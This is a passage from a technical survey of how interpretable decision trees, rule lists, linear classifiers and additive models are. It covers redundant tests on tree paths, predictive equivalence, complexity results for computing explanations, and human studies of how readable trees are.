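In some decision trees, every test on every path is necessary. One such tree tests x1, then returns the value of x2 if x1=0 and of x3 if x1=1. It has four leaves, with two tests on each path. Another is the complete tree for parity, where the class depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. Each of its 2ᵐ paths tests all m features.

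These examples make redundancy look less like a defect. A tree that settles the easy cases early gives them short paths but puts redundant tests on the paths of the harder cases. A designer might well accept those tests to keep the short paths, although Izza and colleagues treat the redundancy as a failure of interpretability.

### How common redundancy is

Izza and colleagues (2022) trained decision trees on 67 public datasets with 2 to 58 features, using two learners. One was Interpretable AI (IAI), a tool intended to produce interpretable trees, which they limited to six tests per path. The other was Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), an older program, which they ran with pruning to keep the trees shallow. They then checked every path for redundant features.

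On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. These redundant paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of the feature space, respectively. The percentages vary widely from tree to tree, as a selection of the IAI trees shows.

| Dataset | Leaves | Test accuracy | Paths with a redundant feature | Feature space on those paths | Mean share of redundant features on them |
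|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 22 | 96% | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| kr-vs-kp | 25 | 96% | 80% | 75% | 33% |
| mushroom | 20 | 100% | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| lending | 23 | 73% | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| adult | 42 | 78% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| bank | 57 | 88% | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| letter | 64 | 58% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| pendigits | 61 | 88% | none | none | – |

Very accurate trees can still be redundant, as those for car, kr-vs-kp and mushroom are. Redundancy also does not grow with the number of leaves, since the trees for letter and pendigits are the largest in the table and have almost none. Their shape is probably part of the reason. The letter tree has 64 leaves, the most possible with six tests per path, so it is complete and every leaf has another leaf beside it. The number of classes probably matters as well. The classes are 26 letters or ten digits, so changing the answer to a test usually leads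 to a different class, which makes the test necessary.

The amount of redundancy on a path is mostly modest. Across the 27 IAI trees in the published table that have redundant paths, the mean share of redundant features on those paths averages about 26%, or one or two tests on a path of six. A reader can probably tolerate one unnecessary test out of six, though it will mislead them about that feature. The worst path in the car tree is harder to tolerate, because 80% of its features are redundant.

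A weakness of the coverage figures is that they count every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real case has. In the tree for the biodegradation dataset, 30% of the paths are redundant but cover only 1% of the feature space, and real cases might follow them much more or much less often. *No silver bullet* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring redundancy for each instance in the data. For many datasets, some instances had no redundant features. On the worst dataset for IAI, though, an average of about 60% of the features on an instance's path were redundant, and the worst result for ITI was higher.

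Trees from learners that search for the best possible small tree do no better. Izza and colleagues checked four published trees built by GOSDT or its predecessor, which produced the tic-tac-toe tree. They found redundancy on 55% to 75% of each tree's paths, with the highest share in the tic-tac-toe tree. A tree built by a different optimal learner, BinOCT, for an artificial dataset called monk1 had redundancy on only 28% of its paths. Redundancy is to be expected because these algorithms penalise leaves, and redundant tests on a path add no penalty if the tree needs those tests for other cases.

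Izza and colleagues also examined 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and found that every tree had redundancy, on between 11% and 80% of its paths. This is less striking than it sounds, because eight of the trees have just three leaves and one redundant path each, as the tree for "x1 and x2" must. But it does show that people had been publishing such trees as examples of clarity for decades, apparently without mentioning the redundancy.

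Longer paths contain more redundancy. One tree that ITI learned from thyroid data has a path with 40 tests, but the abductive explanations inside it use only five or six features. Some of this difference probably comes from repeated tests and not from redundant features, since ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path. *No silver bullet* gives a medical example from another group, a tree published in 2020 for diagnosing coronary artery disease. On one path that ends in a diagnosis of the disease, at least 10 of the 19 tests are redundant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev could not get the tree in a form that software could analyse, so they inspected it themselves and may have missed other redundant tests. This example fits a little awkwardly with their thesis because they found the redundancy by reading the tree, although they had been studying such redundancy for years.

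### Whether a redundant path is a bad explanation

The redundancy is real, then, and often considerable. It is less clear that it has the consequence Izza and colleagues draw from it.

A redundant path is still a sufficient set, so it is a correct explanation. The reader goes wrong only by inferring that every test was needed, a natural inference that can be harmful. If a bank tells an applicant that the refusal followed from age, income and a recent default, the applicant may spend a year raising their income when the default alone was enough for a refusal.

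How well a path explains a prediction depends largely on what the reader wants to know. A path describes the computation by listing the program's tests in order. For someone who wants to reproduce the prediction for (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) step by step, none of the five tests is redundant, because the program carried out all five. An abductive explanation describes the function that the tree computes, so it would be the same for any other program that computes this function. Someone who suspects a data-entry error needs the abductive explanation. Unlike the path, it shows that correcting any or all of the values for the centre, top left and bottom left cannot change the prediction.

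Izza and colleagues are right that the path through a decision tree is a poor way to show which features determined a prediction. People who recommend trees can still use the path to show what the program did, and compute a shorter explanation when a customer or patient asks for the reason.

The link between short explanations and interpretability is even weaker, and the function from the worst-case proof is the best evidence against it. The path through its tree may contain a hundred tests, but "class 1 if any feature is 1" describes the whole model, and anyone who understands that rule can immediately find the one-feature explanation. The formal researchers could reply that such a reader has understood the function and not the tree. That is true, but this tree is so regular that most readers could quickly work out one from the other.

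The parity tree, by contrast, has no redundancy, yet its explanations are as long as explanations can be, and with ten features it has 1,024 leaves. Redundancy measures the difference between a path and the explanation inside it, not how long that explanation is or how hard the model is to understand. The pendigits tree scores perfectly on redundancy and the car tree scores very badly, but a person trying to learn how a model works would surely prefer the car tree, which has only 22 leaves.

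Even if a tree is small and optimal, reading a path off it does not reliably give a short reason for the prediction. This narrower claim undermines one popular argument for trees, but it does not count against their simulatability in Lipton's sense.

### Different trees for the same function

Researchers who work on interpretable models have largely accepted the criticism about redundancy. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) cites the work on redundancy and proposes a remedy. Its co-authors include Rudin and Margo Seltzer, who helped create the algorithm behind the tic-tac-toe tree.

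Different decision trees can compute the same function, a property called *predictive equivalence*. For example, a tree for "x1 and x2" can test either feature first. On the input (1, 0), the tree that starts with x1 needs two tests, the first of which is redundant, while the tree that starts with x2 stops after one. On (0, 1), the reverse is true. Neither order is better, and a learning algorithm will return one of the trees arbitrarily. The redundancy on a particular path can therefore result from the learner's arbitrary ordering of the tests.

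This arbitrariness has practical effects. If x1 is missing and x2=0, a person cannot get past the root of the tree that tests x1 first, even though x2=0 already determines that the prediction is class 0. Some popular feature-importance scores depend on where a feature appears in the tree, so they give different results for two trees that always make the same predictions. If testing x1 requires an expensive scan, using the tree that tests x1 first means paying for the scan even when x2=0 makes it unnecessary.

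Equivalent trees are very common. McTavish and colleagues listed all the near-optimal trees for four datasets and counted the different functions they compute.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial redundancies | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

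These averages over repeated runs vary a good deal, but only 8% to 20% of the trees represent distinct functions. Counting trees therefore greatly overstates the variety in a Rashomon set, which matters for Rudin's argument that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model.

The remedy is to stop treating the tree's layout as part of the model. McTavish and colleagues collect the paths for each class, write them as one long "or" of "ands", and simplify the result with the Quine–McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s for finding the shortest such formula. For the tic-tac-toe tree this gives

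class 1: x1=1, or (x2=1 and x4=1), or (x2=1 and x5=1), or (x3=1 and x4=1), or (x3=1 and x5=1);

class 0: (x1=0, x2=0 and x3=0), or (x1=0, x4=0 and x5=0).

The simplification turns eight paths with 29 tests into seven rules with 15 conditions, and these rules are the same combinations that the audit found. Any rule that an instance satisfies explains its prediction. McTavish and colleagues prove that no feature in such a rule is redundant, and present this as the answer to Izza and colleagues. They also prove that the formula gives a prediction for an incomplete record whenever every way of filling in the missing values would lead to the same class. For example, if X holds the bottom-right and top-right corners, the formula gives class 1 without any information about the centre. The same simplification deals with both redundancy and missing values because a redundant feature is one that can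 be missing without affecting the prediction.

The shortest formula may omit some irreducible explanations (prime implicants). McTavish and colleagues give a tree with three such explanations for a positive prediction, but the formula lists only two, because those two already cover every positive case. Users who want all the explanations need a longer formula. The tic-tac-toe formula already lists all of its prime implicants.

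This is a good reply, but the main point still holds, because the explanations without redundancy come from a formula that a program derives from the tree, rather than from reading the tree itself. The reply does preserve the idea of a model that people can read as a whole, since seven short rules are arguably at least as readable as the tree.

### Sparse decisions from models of any size

Rudin's group has also proposed measuring the simplicity of individual decisions instead of whole models. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large loan because the applicant has no credit history. The model may use dozens of features, but the lack of credit history outweighs everything in the applicant's favour. The paper's measure, the *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV), is 1 for this decision because one factor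 is enough to explain it.

To compute an SEV, one compares the applicant with a reference point. Each feature can take either the applicant's value or the reference value, so the mixtures form the corners of a hypercube. In one version, the SEV is the smallest number of features that must be set to their reference values to change the prediction. With the empty tic-tac-toe board as the reference, the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) has an SEV of 1, since removing either X gives class 0. The board with all four corners has an SEV of 2, since the X's in both corners on one of the diagonals have to be removed.

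This version is closer to a contrastive explanation than to an abductive one, but its guarantee is weaker than the formal guarantee of either. It considers only two values for each feature, the applicant's and the reference's, so it guarantees nothing about incomes between the two. It also depends on the choice of reference. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) allows more flexible reference points, partly to make the explanations more credible, and adds a variant designed for trees.

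Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the measure because a person subject to a decision "does not care about variables that do not contribute to the decision". Researchers on the formal side make the same complaint about redundant paths. Sun, Chen and colleagues also report that many models that are not sparse overall already produce sparse decisions, and that training can lower the SEV further without loss of accuracy. If that holds generally, short explanations are no longer much of a reason to choose a small tree. The case for small trees then has to rest on Rudin's other arguments, such as the ability to notice that a model omits something important.

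### Removing the redundancy

Removing redundant features from a path takes very little computation. For each path to another class, the program lists the features on which that path conflicts with the instance's path. Any set that includes at least one feature from each list (a hitting set) guarantees the prediction.

For the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the three paths to class 0 give the lists {3}, {5} and {2, 5}. The explanation must contain features 3 and 5, which also cover the third list, so it is {3, 5}. For (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which the tree assigns to class 0, the five paths to class 1 give {1}, {4}, {5}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}, so the explanation is {1, 4, 5}. When the lists leave a choice of features, the program chooses by deletion, starting from the features on the path.

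Writing out all the paths of a large tree can take a lot of space, so Izza and colleagues also give a version that goes through the tree once for each feature it tries to drop. Its running time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. On the IAI trees, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. On the ITI trees it took an average of 0.29 seconds, which is longer than training took but still short. Finding a smallest abductive explanation, by contrast, is NP-hard even for trees, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

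A person can also verify {3, 5} without the program, by checking that each of the three paths to class 0 contains x3=0 or x5=0. This is much easier than finding the pair, though it would become tedious for a tree with 60 leaves.

In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) base a reply to McTavish and colleagues on these fast algorithms. They accept that equivalent trees are a problem but object to using the Quine–McCluskey method. The method lists every prime implicant before it looks for the shortest formula, and they prove that for some trees this list grows exponentially with the size of the tree. In practice, they say, it can handle a few tens of variables at most. It may also report two equivalent trees as different, though it never reports non-equivalent trees as equivalent. This error can occur because a function may have several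 shortest formulas, so the comparison works only if the program always picks the same one, and they doubt that ordinary programming languages guarantee this.

All of this work can be done without the shortest formula. Two trees differ exactly when some input reaches one class in the first tree and a different class in the second. A program can check for this by comparing each path in one tree with each path in the other, which takes time polynomial in the size of the trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that predicting from incomplete records and finding irredundant explanations can also be done in polynomial time. On trees chosen to trigger the worst case, their algorithms were orders of magnitude faster.

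The objection is weak for small trees. McTavish and colleagues had already argued that a tree with few leaves involves few variables, which keeps the simplification quick, and small trees are the ones people recommend for their interpretability. The shortest formula is also never larger than the original tree, and it gives people something to read, unlike a program that explains one prediction at a time. For large trees, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's method is clearly better.

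A program can remove a decision tree's redundant tests in a fraction of a second, while the same task might take hours or never finish for some other models. This is a considerable advantage for trees, and Izza and colleagues accept it as a justification for the informal belief that trees are interpretable.

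## How hard simple models are to question

Decision trees do well if we measure interpretability by how little computation it takes to answer questions about a model's predictions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this measure to define what makes one class of models more interpretable than another. They were outside the circle around Marques-Silva, and wanted to know whether common beliefs about which models are interpretable have a counterpart in the theory of computation.

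An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If that power is three, doubling the input makes the program at most about eight times slower. With exponential growth, a single extra feature may double the running time. The input here includes the model itself, so a tree with more leaves is a larger input.

A yes/no problem belongs to *NP* if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking one setting is fast, but n variables have 2ⁿ settings. Satisfiability is *NP-complete*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

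For *coNP-complete* problems, a "no" answer has evidence that is easy to check. Asking whether a set of features is sufficient has this form, because one counterexample shows that it is not. Asking whether any sufficient set of at most k features exists can be harder, since someone who guesses the right set may have no quick way to confirm it. Such problems belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. *#P-complete* problems ask how many solutions there are, and researchers believe that they are harder than all the others.

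### Rule lists

A person can run a rule list as easily as a tree, but the rule list's predictions are harder to explain. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this in *No silver bullet* with an example that has six yes/no features.

| Rule | Condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1=1, x3=1 | 1 |
| 2 | x2=1, x4=1, x6=1 | 0 |
| 3 | x1=0, x3=1 | 1 |
| 4 | x4=1, x6=1 | 0 |
| 5 | x1=0, x3=0 | 1 |
| 6 | x6=1 | 0 |
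| Default | none of the above | 1 |

The instance (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) fails rule 1 and meets the condition of rule 2, so it gets class 0. The set {2, 4, 6} is not sufficient for this prediction, although rule 2 only requires x2, x4 and x6 to be 1. If x1 and x3 were also 1, rule 1 would apply first and the class would be 1. Unlike the tests on a tree path, the condition of a rule in a list may not be enough to fix the prediction, because the rules above it must also fail.

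To repair the explanation, a reader has to fix either x1=0 or x3=0 so that rule 1 cannot apply. Adding x1 gives {1, 2, 4, 6}, which is irreducible. Adding x3 gives {2, 3, 4, 6}, in which feature 2 is redundant. If x2 changed to 0, rules 2 and 3 would both fail and rule 4 would still give class 0, so {3, 4, 6} is enough. The instance has exactly two abductive explanations, {3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 6}, although Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mention only the shorter one. To find the shorter one, a reader has to check the rules below the one that applied as well as those above it.

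If all six features are 0, rule 5 applies and gives class 1. Its condition is not sufficient either, since rule 4 would give class 0 if x4 and x6 were 1. x6=0 is sufficient by itself, although rule 5 doesn't mention x6. A reader might well notice this, because all three rules for class 0 require x6=1. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mistakenly write that the default applies to this instance, and their error lends some support to their view that such lists are hard to read.

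A rule's condition can also be longer than necessary. In another of their lists, the rule that applies requires x1 to x5 all to be 1, but x1=1 and x2=1 are enough to determine the class, because other rules give the same class if any of the remaining three features is 0. The example is somewhat artificial, because the whole list computes only "x1 and x2" and a penalty on length during learning would favour a shorter list.

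The three-rule list for predicting arrests is closer to what advocates of interpretable models recommend, and a person can explain its predictions by hand. For example, a 22-year-old woman with one prior offence gets the default prediction, "no arrest". The second and third rules don't apply because she has only one prior offence, and either her age or her sex is enough to exclude the first. The prediction therefore has two abductive explanations, offences with age and offences with sex, and a careful reader can find both.

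To measure redundancy in longer lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev assumed that a person would read off the condition of the rule that applied and, for each earlier rule, the first part of its condition that the instance fails. The result is always a sufficient set. They tested lists that CN2, a rule learner from 1989, produced from public datasets. In the worst datasets, about half of the conditions in these explanations were redundant on average.

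That 2023 figure may be too high for a careful reader, because the recipe in the experiment blocks every earlier rule, even those that give the same class and so need no blocking. Elsewhere in the same paper, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest that readers block only the earlier rules for other classes. This would leave fewer unnecessary conditions, though the examples above show that it would not remove them all.

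### Whether a prediction can change

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to an instance can change a rule list's prediction. For a tree, one only has to look for a leaf with another class. Finding a rule for another class in a list is not enough, because the rules above it may already cover every case that meets its condition.

The problem is in NP because anyone who proposes a changed instance can run the list on it and see the class. To show that the problem is as hard as satisfiability, the proof turns a formula into a rule list. The formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a=1 or b=1 or c=0". This clause is false in only one case, when a=0, b=0 and c=1. The proof adds a new feature z and writes one rule for each clause, which here is

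if z=1, a=0, b=0 and c=1, then class 0.

The rule after these is "if z=1, then class 1", and the rest of the list gives class 0 whenever z=0. An input therefore gets class 1 exactly when z=1 and its other values make every clause true. An instance with z=0 gets class 0, and its class can change exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for deciding whether an instance's class can change in a rule list would therefore also solve satisfiability.

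In practice, a single training case with another class shows that the prediction can change. The difficulty becomes more relevant if the rule "if w=1, then class 1" is added at the top of the list. The class of an instance with w=0 can then obviously change, but deciding whether it can change while w stays at 0 is as hard as the original problem. This amounts to asking whether {w} is a sufficient set, and the deletion algorithm has to answer a question of this kind for each feature it tries to remove. Even so, the satisfiability-based software that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used took only a small fraction of a second per instance.

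### Rule sets

The unordered rules of a rule set may give an input conflicting classes or no class. For example, with the rules "if x1=1, then class 1" and "if x2=1, then class 0", the input (1, 1) gets both classes and (0, 0) gets neither. No set of features can guarantee the prediction for such an input, because it has no single prediction.

In 2016, Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors proposed a way of learning rule sets that tries to limit overlap between rules, but only on the cases in the dataset. Two years later, Ignatiev and co-authors pointed out that the rules can still clash on other inputs, and developed methods that prevent this. As of 2023, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method that guarantees both that the rules never clash and that every input gets a prediction. They report a conjecture that learning such rule sets is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

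Checking a finished rule set for clashes is easy. Two rules that predict different classes clash unless they require incompatible values of some feature. Gaps are harder to find, because deciding whether a set of rules covers every input is coNP-complete in general. A default rule fills the gaps and a priority order settles the clashes, but then the reader again has to know which other rules did not apply.

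A rule set without clashes or gaps has an advantage over a rule list. If a rule applies, no rule for another class can apply to the same input, so the rule's condition is a sufficient set, like a tree path, though it may contain redundant features. For someone who only needs a correct explanation and can accept some redundancy, such rule sets are easier to explain than rule lists, although Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write that they seem at least as difficult.

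### Trees, linear classifiers and neural networks

Barceló and colleagues compare decision trees, linear classifiers and multilayer neural networks, all with yes/no features. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and predicts class 1 if the total reaches a threshold.

They illustrate their questions with a journal whose software rejects a submission. The submitter might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for the smallest set of features, such as the paper's length and font size, that guaranteed the rejection. The submitter might also ask how often papers with a certain feature are accepted. To answer this, a program fixes that feature and counts the ways of filling in the others (the *completions*) that lead to acceptance.

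| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given sufficient set | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Counting the instances that get a given class is easy for trees because their paths never overlap. In the tic-tac-toe tree, the paths to class 1 cover 16, 4, 2, 2 and 1 boards, so 25 of the 32 boards get class 1. Finding the smallest change that alters the class is also easy. A program counts the tests that the instance fails on each path to another class and takes the lowest count. For the board where X holds all four corners but not the centre, the counts are two, three and two, so at least two squares have to change.

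The smallest sufficient set is harder to find, because it is the smallest hitting set of these groups of failed tests, meaning the smallest set that contains at least one feature from each group. The best feature to choose from one group depends on the choices from the others, and no known method always finds the smallest combination quickly.

A linear classifier doesn't have this problem, because a feature's weight doesn't depend on the other features. Suppose four features have weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, all four are present, and a total of at least 6 gives class 1. To find the smallest sufficient set, a program can add features in order of weight, assuming that the rest are absent. The first gives only 5, so no single feature is enough, but the first two give 8, so they are sufficient. The same order also gives the smallest change that alters the class. Removing the first feature lowers the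 total from 11 to 6, which still gives class 1, and removing the second as well lowers it to 3, which doesn't.

Counting completions is hard for linear classifiers because many different combinations of features may reach the threshold, and there are no separate paths to add up. The problem is equivalent to counting the ways to choose objects that fit into a bag with a weight limit. Counting is much easier when the weights are small whole numbers. With 50 features and weights from 0 to 10, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations but at most 501 possible totals, so a program can tally how many combinations give each total. The #P-complete entry for linear classifiers therefore depends on weights with many digits. Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast algorithm can closely approximate the count for linear classifiers but not, under standard assumptions, for networks.

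The table supports the common belief that trees and linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks, except that counting is in the same complexity class for linear classifiers and networks. It doesn't rank trees against linear classifiers, because linear classifiers are easier for finding the smallest sufficient set, trees are easier for counting, and the two are equal on the other two questions. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of questions.

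The difficulty also depends on the exact question. Finding a sufficient set of features is harder for trees than for linear classifiers only if the set has to be the smallest. A program can find an irreducible set, from which no feature can be removed, in polynomial time for either kind of model. The theory doesn't determine whether an explanation with four features is an acceptable substitute for one with three, yet the comparison between trees and linear classifiers depends on it.

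These categories are also too coarse to distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using finer complexity classes and restricting the weights, Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest change is easier to find for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, though not that it is easier for 6 layers than for 12. The result assumes that the finer classes are distinct.

### One prediction or the whole model

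All these questions concern a single prediction. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask similar questions about a model's behaviour on all inputs. They call a set of features globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every instance, meaning that the features outside it never affect any prediction.

For linear classifiers, finding the smallest set of features that is sufficient for every prediction (the global problem) is coNP-complete, while finding the smallest sufficient set for one prediction (the local problem) takes polynomial time. For decision trees, the global problem takes polynomial time and the local one is NP-complete. The global problem is also easier than the local one for neural networks.

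The result for trees makes sense because there is only one irreducible sufficient set globally, although there may be many locally. The global set contains every feature that ever makes a difference, so a program can examine each feature separately. For a tree, it looks for two paths to different classes that conflict only on that feature. In a linear classifier, a feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the others brings the total just short of the threshold, and finding such a combination can be very hard.

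The global answer may not be useful, even when it is easy to compute. In the tic-tac-toe tree, each of the five squares affects the prediction on some board, so the only irreducible globally sufficient set contains all five. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) make the same criticism of the definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Their relaxed definition requires only that fixing the features preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability, averaged over all inputs.

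They prove that a program can find an irreducible set of this kind in polynomial time for trees with independent features, and also for neural networks if "all inputs" means the cases in a fixed dataset. Removing features one at a time works because fixing another feature can never lower the average. For a single prediction, fixing another feature can lower the probability, and the corresponding problem is NP-hard even for trees. On this global question, then, trees are no longer in an easier theoretical class than networks, although the result for networks doesn't extend to cases outside the dataset.

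### Small ensembles

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, in which several models vote on the class. They found that whether an ensemble of a few simple models is still simple depends on which models it combines.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for an ensemble of two linear classifiers, checking a sufficient set is coNP-complete and finding the smallest change is NP-complete, although both tasks take polynomial time for one classifier. They use subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to an exact target. Two classifiers can express an exact target if the ensemble predicts class 1 only when both do. For a target of 100, one classifier requires a total of at least 100 and the other a total of at most 100.

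Combinations of a few trees are easier to question. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so three trees with 20 leaves each allow at most 20³ = 8,000 combinations of leaves, which a program can check one by one. For any fixed number of trees, checking a sufficient set, finding the smallest change and counting completions all take polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient set remains hard, as it is for one tree. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees, and a hundred trees with 20 leaves each allow up to about 10¹³⁰. If the number of trees isn't limited, the difficulty remains even when each tree is tiny.

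Bassan and colleagues conclude that, for computing explanations, an ensemble with a few deep trees is preferable to one with many shallow trees. It is much less clear that a person would find the deep trees easier to understand. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular interpretable model, consists of many small trees, although each group of trees uses only one feature.

### Additive models

An Explainable Boosting Machine is a type of *generalised additive model*, which gives each feature a curve of its own and adds up the results:

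f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ).

Each fᵢ is the curve for one feature and the β's are fixed numbers. For classification, the model predicts class 1 if the total is at least 0. People consider these models interpretable because the features do not interact, so a reader can look at one curve at a time. A linear classifier is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

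*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how hard it is to explain an additive model depends on what produces its curves and which values its features can take. The curves may be splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, or they may come from boosted trees or neural networks.

| Question | Few values per feature, any curves | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, boosted trees or networks |
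|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Whether a feature ever matters | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The method for sufficient sets is the same as for linear classifiers, except that the program first has to find the highest and lowest points of each curve. If a feature has only a few values, the program can try them all. For a spline, it can calculate the extremes directly. But a neural network can produce a very jagged curve even from a single input, and finding its extremes is hard in the worst case.

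The difficulty of checking whether a feature ever matters follows a different pattern. With continuous features, the other curves can usually bring the total arbitrarily close to 0, so any variation in the feature's own curve can change the prediction. For a spline, the program only has to check whether that curve is flat. When each feature has only a few fixed values, the total changes in jumps and may never get close enough to 0 for a small contribution to change the prediction. The program then has to search through combinations of values, as it does for linear classifiers.

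Some of these difficulties depend on minor choices. Sorting a continuous feature into a few ranges, which is common practice for additive models, moves the problem from the last column to the first and makes smallest sufficient sets easy to find. Rounding the model's numbers can make counting practical for features with few values. The choice of output also affects how hard it is to compute Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. For additive models with splines, computing them takes polynomial time if the output is a score but is #P-complete if the output is a class.

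### What the measure leaves out

Barceló and colleagues present their definition as a way to see whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common opinion. They do not claim that it captures what people mean by the term, and they note that it considers only the worst case.

This limitation is serious for small models. Terms such as "NP-complete" describe how difficulty grows across a whole class of models with no limit on size, so they don't measure how hard a single tree or list is to question. Sudoku on boards of any size is NP-complete, for example, but people can solve ordinary Sudoku puzzles by hand. The tic-tac-toe tree has five features, so a program looking for the smallest sufficient set has only 32 sets to try. The rule list at the start of this section has only 64 possible inputs.

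Marques-Silva and Ignatiev overlook this when they conclude from their theorem that interpretability is unattainable for questions about how to change a rule list's prediction. The theorem makes it unlikely that anyone will find a procedure that is fast for all rule lists, but a person with a three-rule list doesn't need one. Their worked examples are better evidence about people than the theorem, because they show how a reader can make mistakes with a list of ordinary length.

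The measure also fails in the other direction, by favouring models that no person could read. With 20 yes/no features, a table that lists every possible input with its class has about a million rows. Because the table is so large, a program can answer all four of Barceló and colleagues' questions in time polynomial in its size, even by trying every set of features. By their definition, such tables are more interpretable than trees for finding smallest sufficient sets and than linear classifiers for counting, and they do no worse on the other questions.

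Additive models show that a task can also be easier for a person than the theory suggests. Finding the exact maximum of a curve computed by a neural network is hard in the worst case, but if the curve is smooth enough to plot, a reader can see roughly where it peaks. The plot doesn't prove where the maximum is, but a rough location is often all the reader needs.

The measure is most useful to institutions that have to use computers to explain many decisions. A bank that uses a decision tree can promise every applicant an irreducible explanation and know that the computing time will stay manageable as the tree grows. With a rule list, the bank's software may be just as fast today, but the bank can't be sure it will be fast on the next list it trains.

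## What people can do with small models and short explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed measuring interpretability by human performance, which requires giving people a model, or an explanation of it, and counting how often they answer correctly. Researchers have run a fair number of such experiments, but apparently none with the explanations recommended by researchers who study formal explanations.

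Studies usually use four tasks as proxies for how well people understand a model. Participants predict the model's output on a new case, spot cases that the model gets wrong, say whether the output would change if the case were different, or make their own decision with the model's help. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) see promise in prediction tasks followed by interviews, and in tasks where people look for bugs or odd cases. The tasks are worth keeping apart because the same model can help people with one and hinder them in another.

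### An untested claim about readers

In *No silver bullet*, a model is comprehensible if a person can find an irreducible explanation by inspection. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that decision trees and rule lists fail this test, and parts of their argument are claims about people. They doubt that most people could find the pair x3=1 and x5=1 in the tic-tac-toe tree, and they think the average person would relate far better to a rule with those two conditions than to the full path with five. They also take it as evident that nine conditions are far easier to understand than 19.

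The experiments measured redundancy and had no participants, so the results apply to a reader who looks no further than the path. We can't tell from them how many readers would do that, or whether the redundancy would cause those readers to make mistakes.

The definition also needs a time limit. A patient person could run the deletion algorithm on the tic-tac-toe tree by hand, since it takes five checks against three paths. If that counts as inspection, the tree is comprehensible. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture that any fixed manual procedure will leave redundancy in some rule lists, but this can only be true of procedures quick enough for people to use. A testable version of the definition would measure the share of people who find an irreducible explanation within, say, two minutes. It could also give partial credit, since the current definition treats a reader who cuts the five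 tests to x2, x3 and x5 the same as one who cuts nothing.

### Depth, length and new concepts

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) is the study most directly relevant to trees. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues analysed 69 people's answers to a survey with 98 questions. The most important influence they found on comprehensibility was question depth, which researchers usually overlook. It is the depth of the deepest leaf that a person has to reach to answer a question. They also criticise learning algorithms that equate comprehensibility with model size, since this can produce trees too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible.

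Question depth varies a lot within a single tree. In the tic-tac-toe tree, classifying a board where X holds the centre takes one test, while classifying the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) takes five. To find out which of those five tests were needed, a reader also has to follow the three paths to class 0, one of which is just as deep. The finding gives Izza and colleagues some support, because long paths do seem to burden readers in a way that a count of leaves would miss. But the burden comes from depth, whether or not the tests are redundant. By this measure, the parity tree is as hard to read as any other tree of its depth, even though it has no redundancy.

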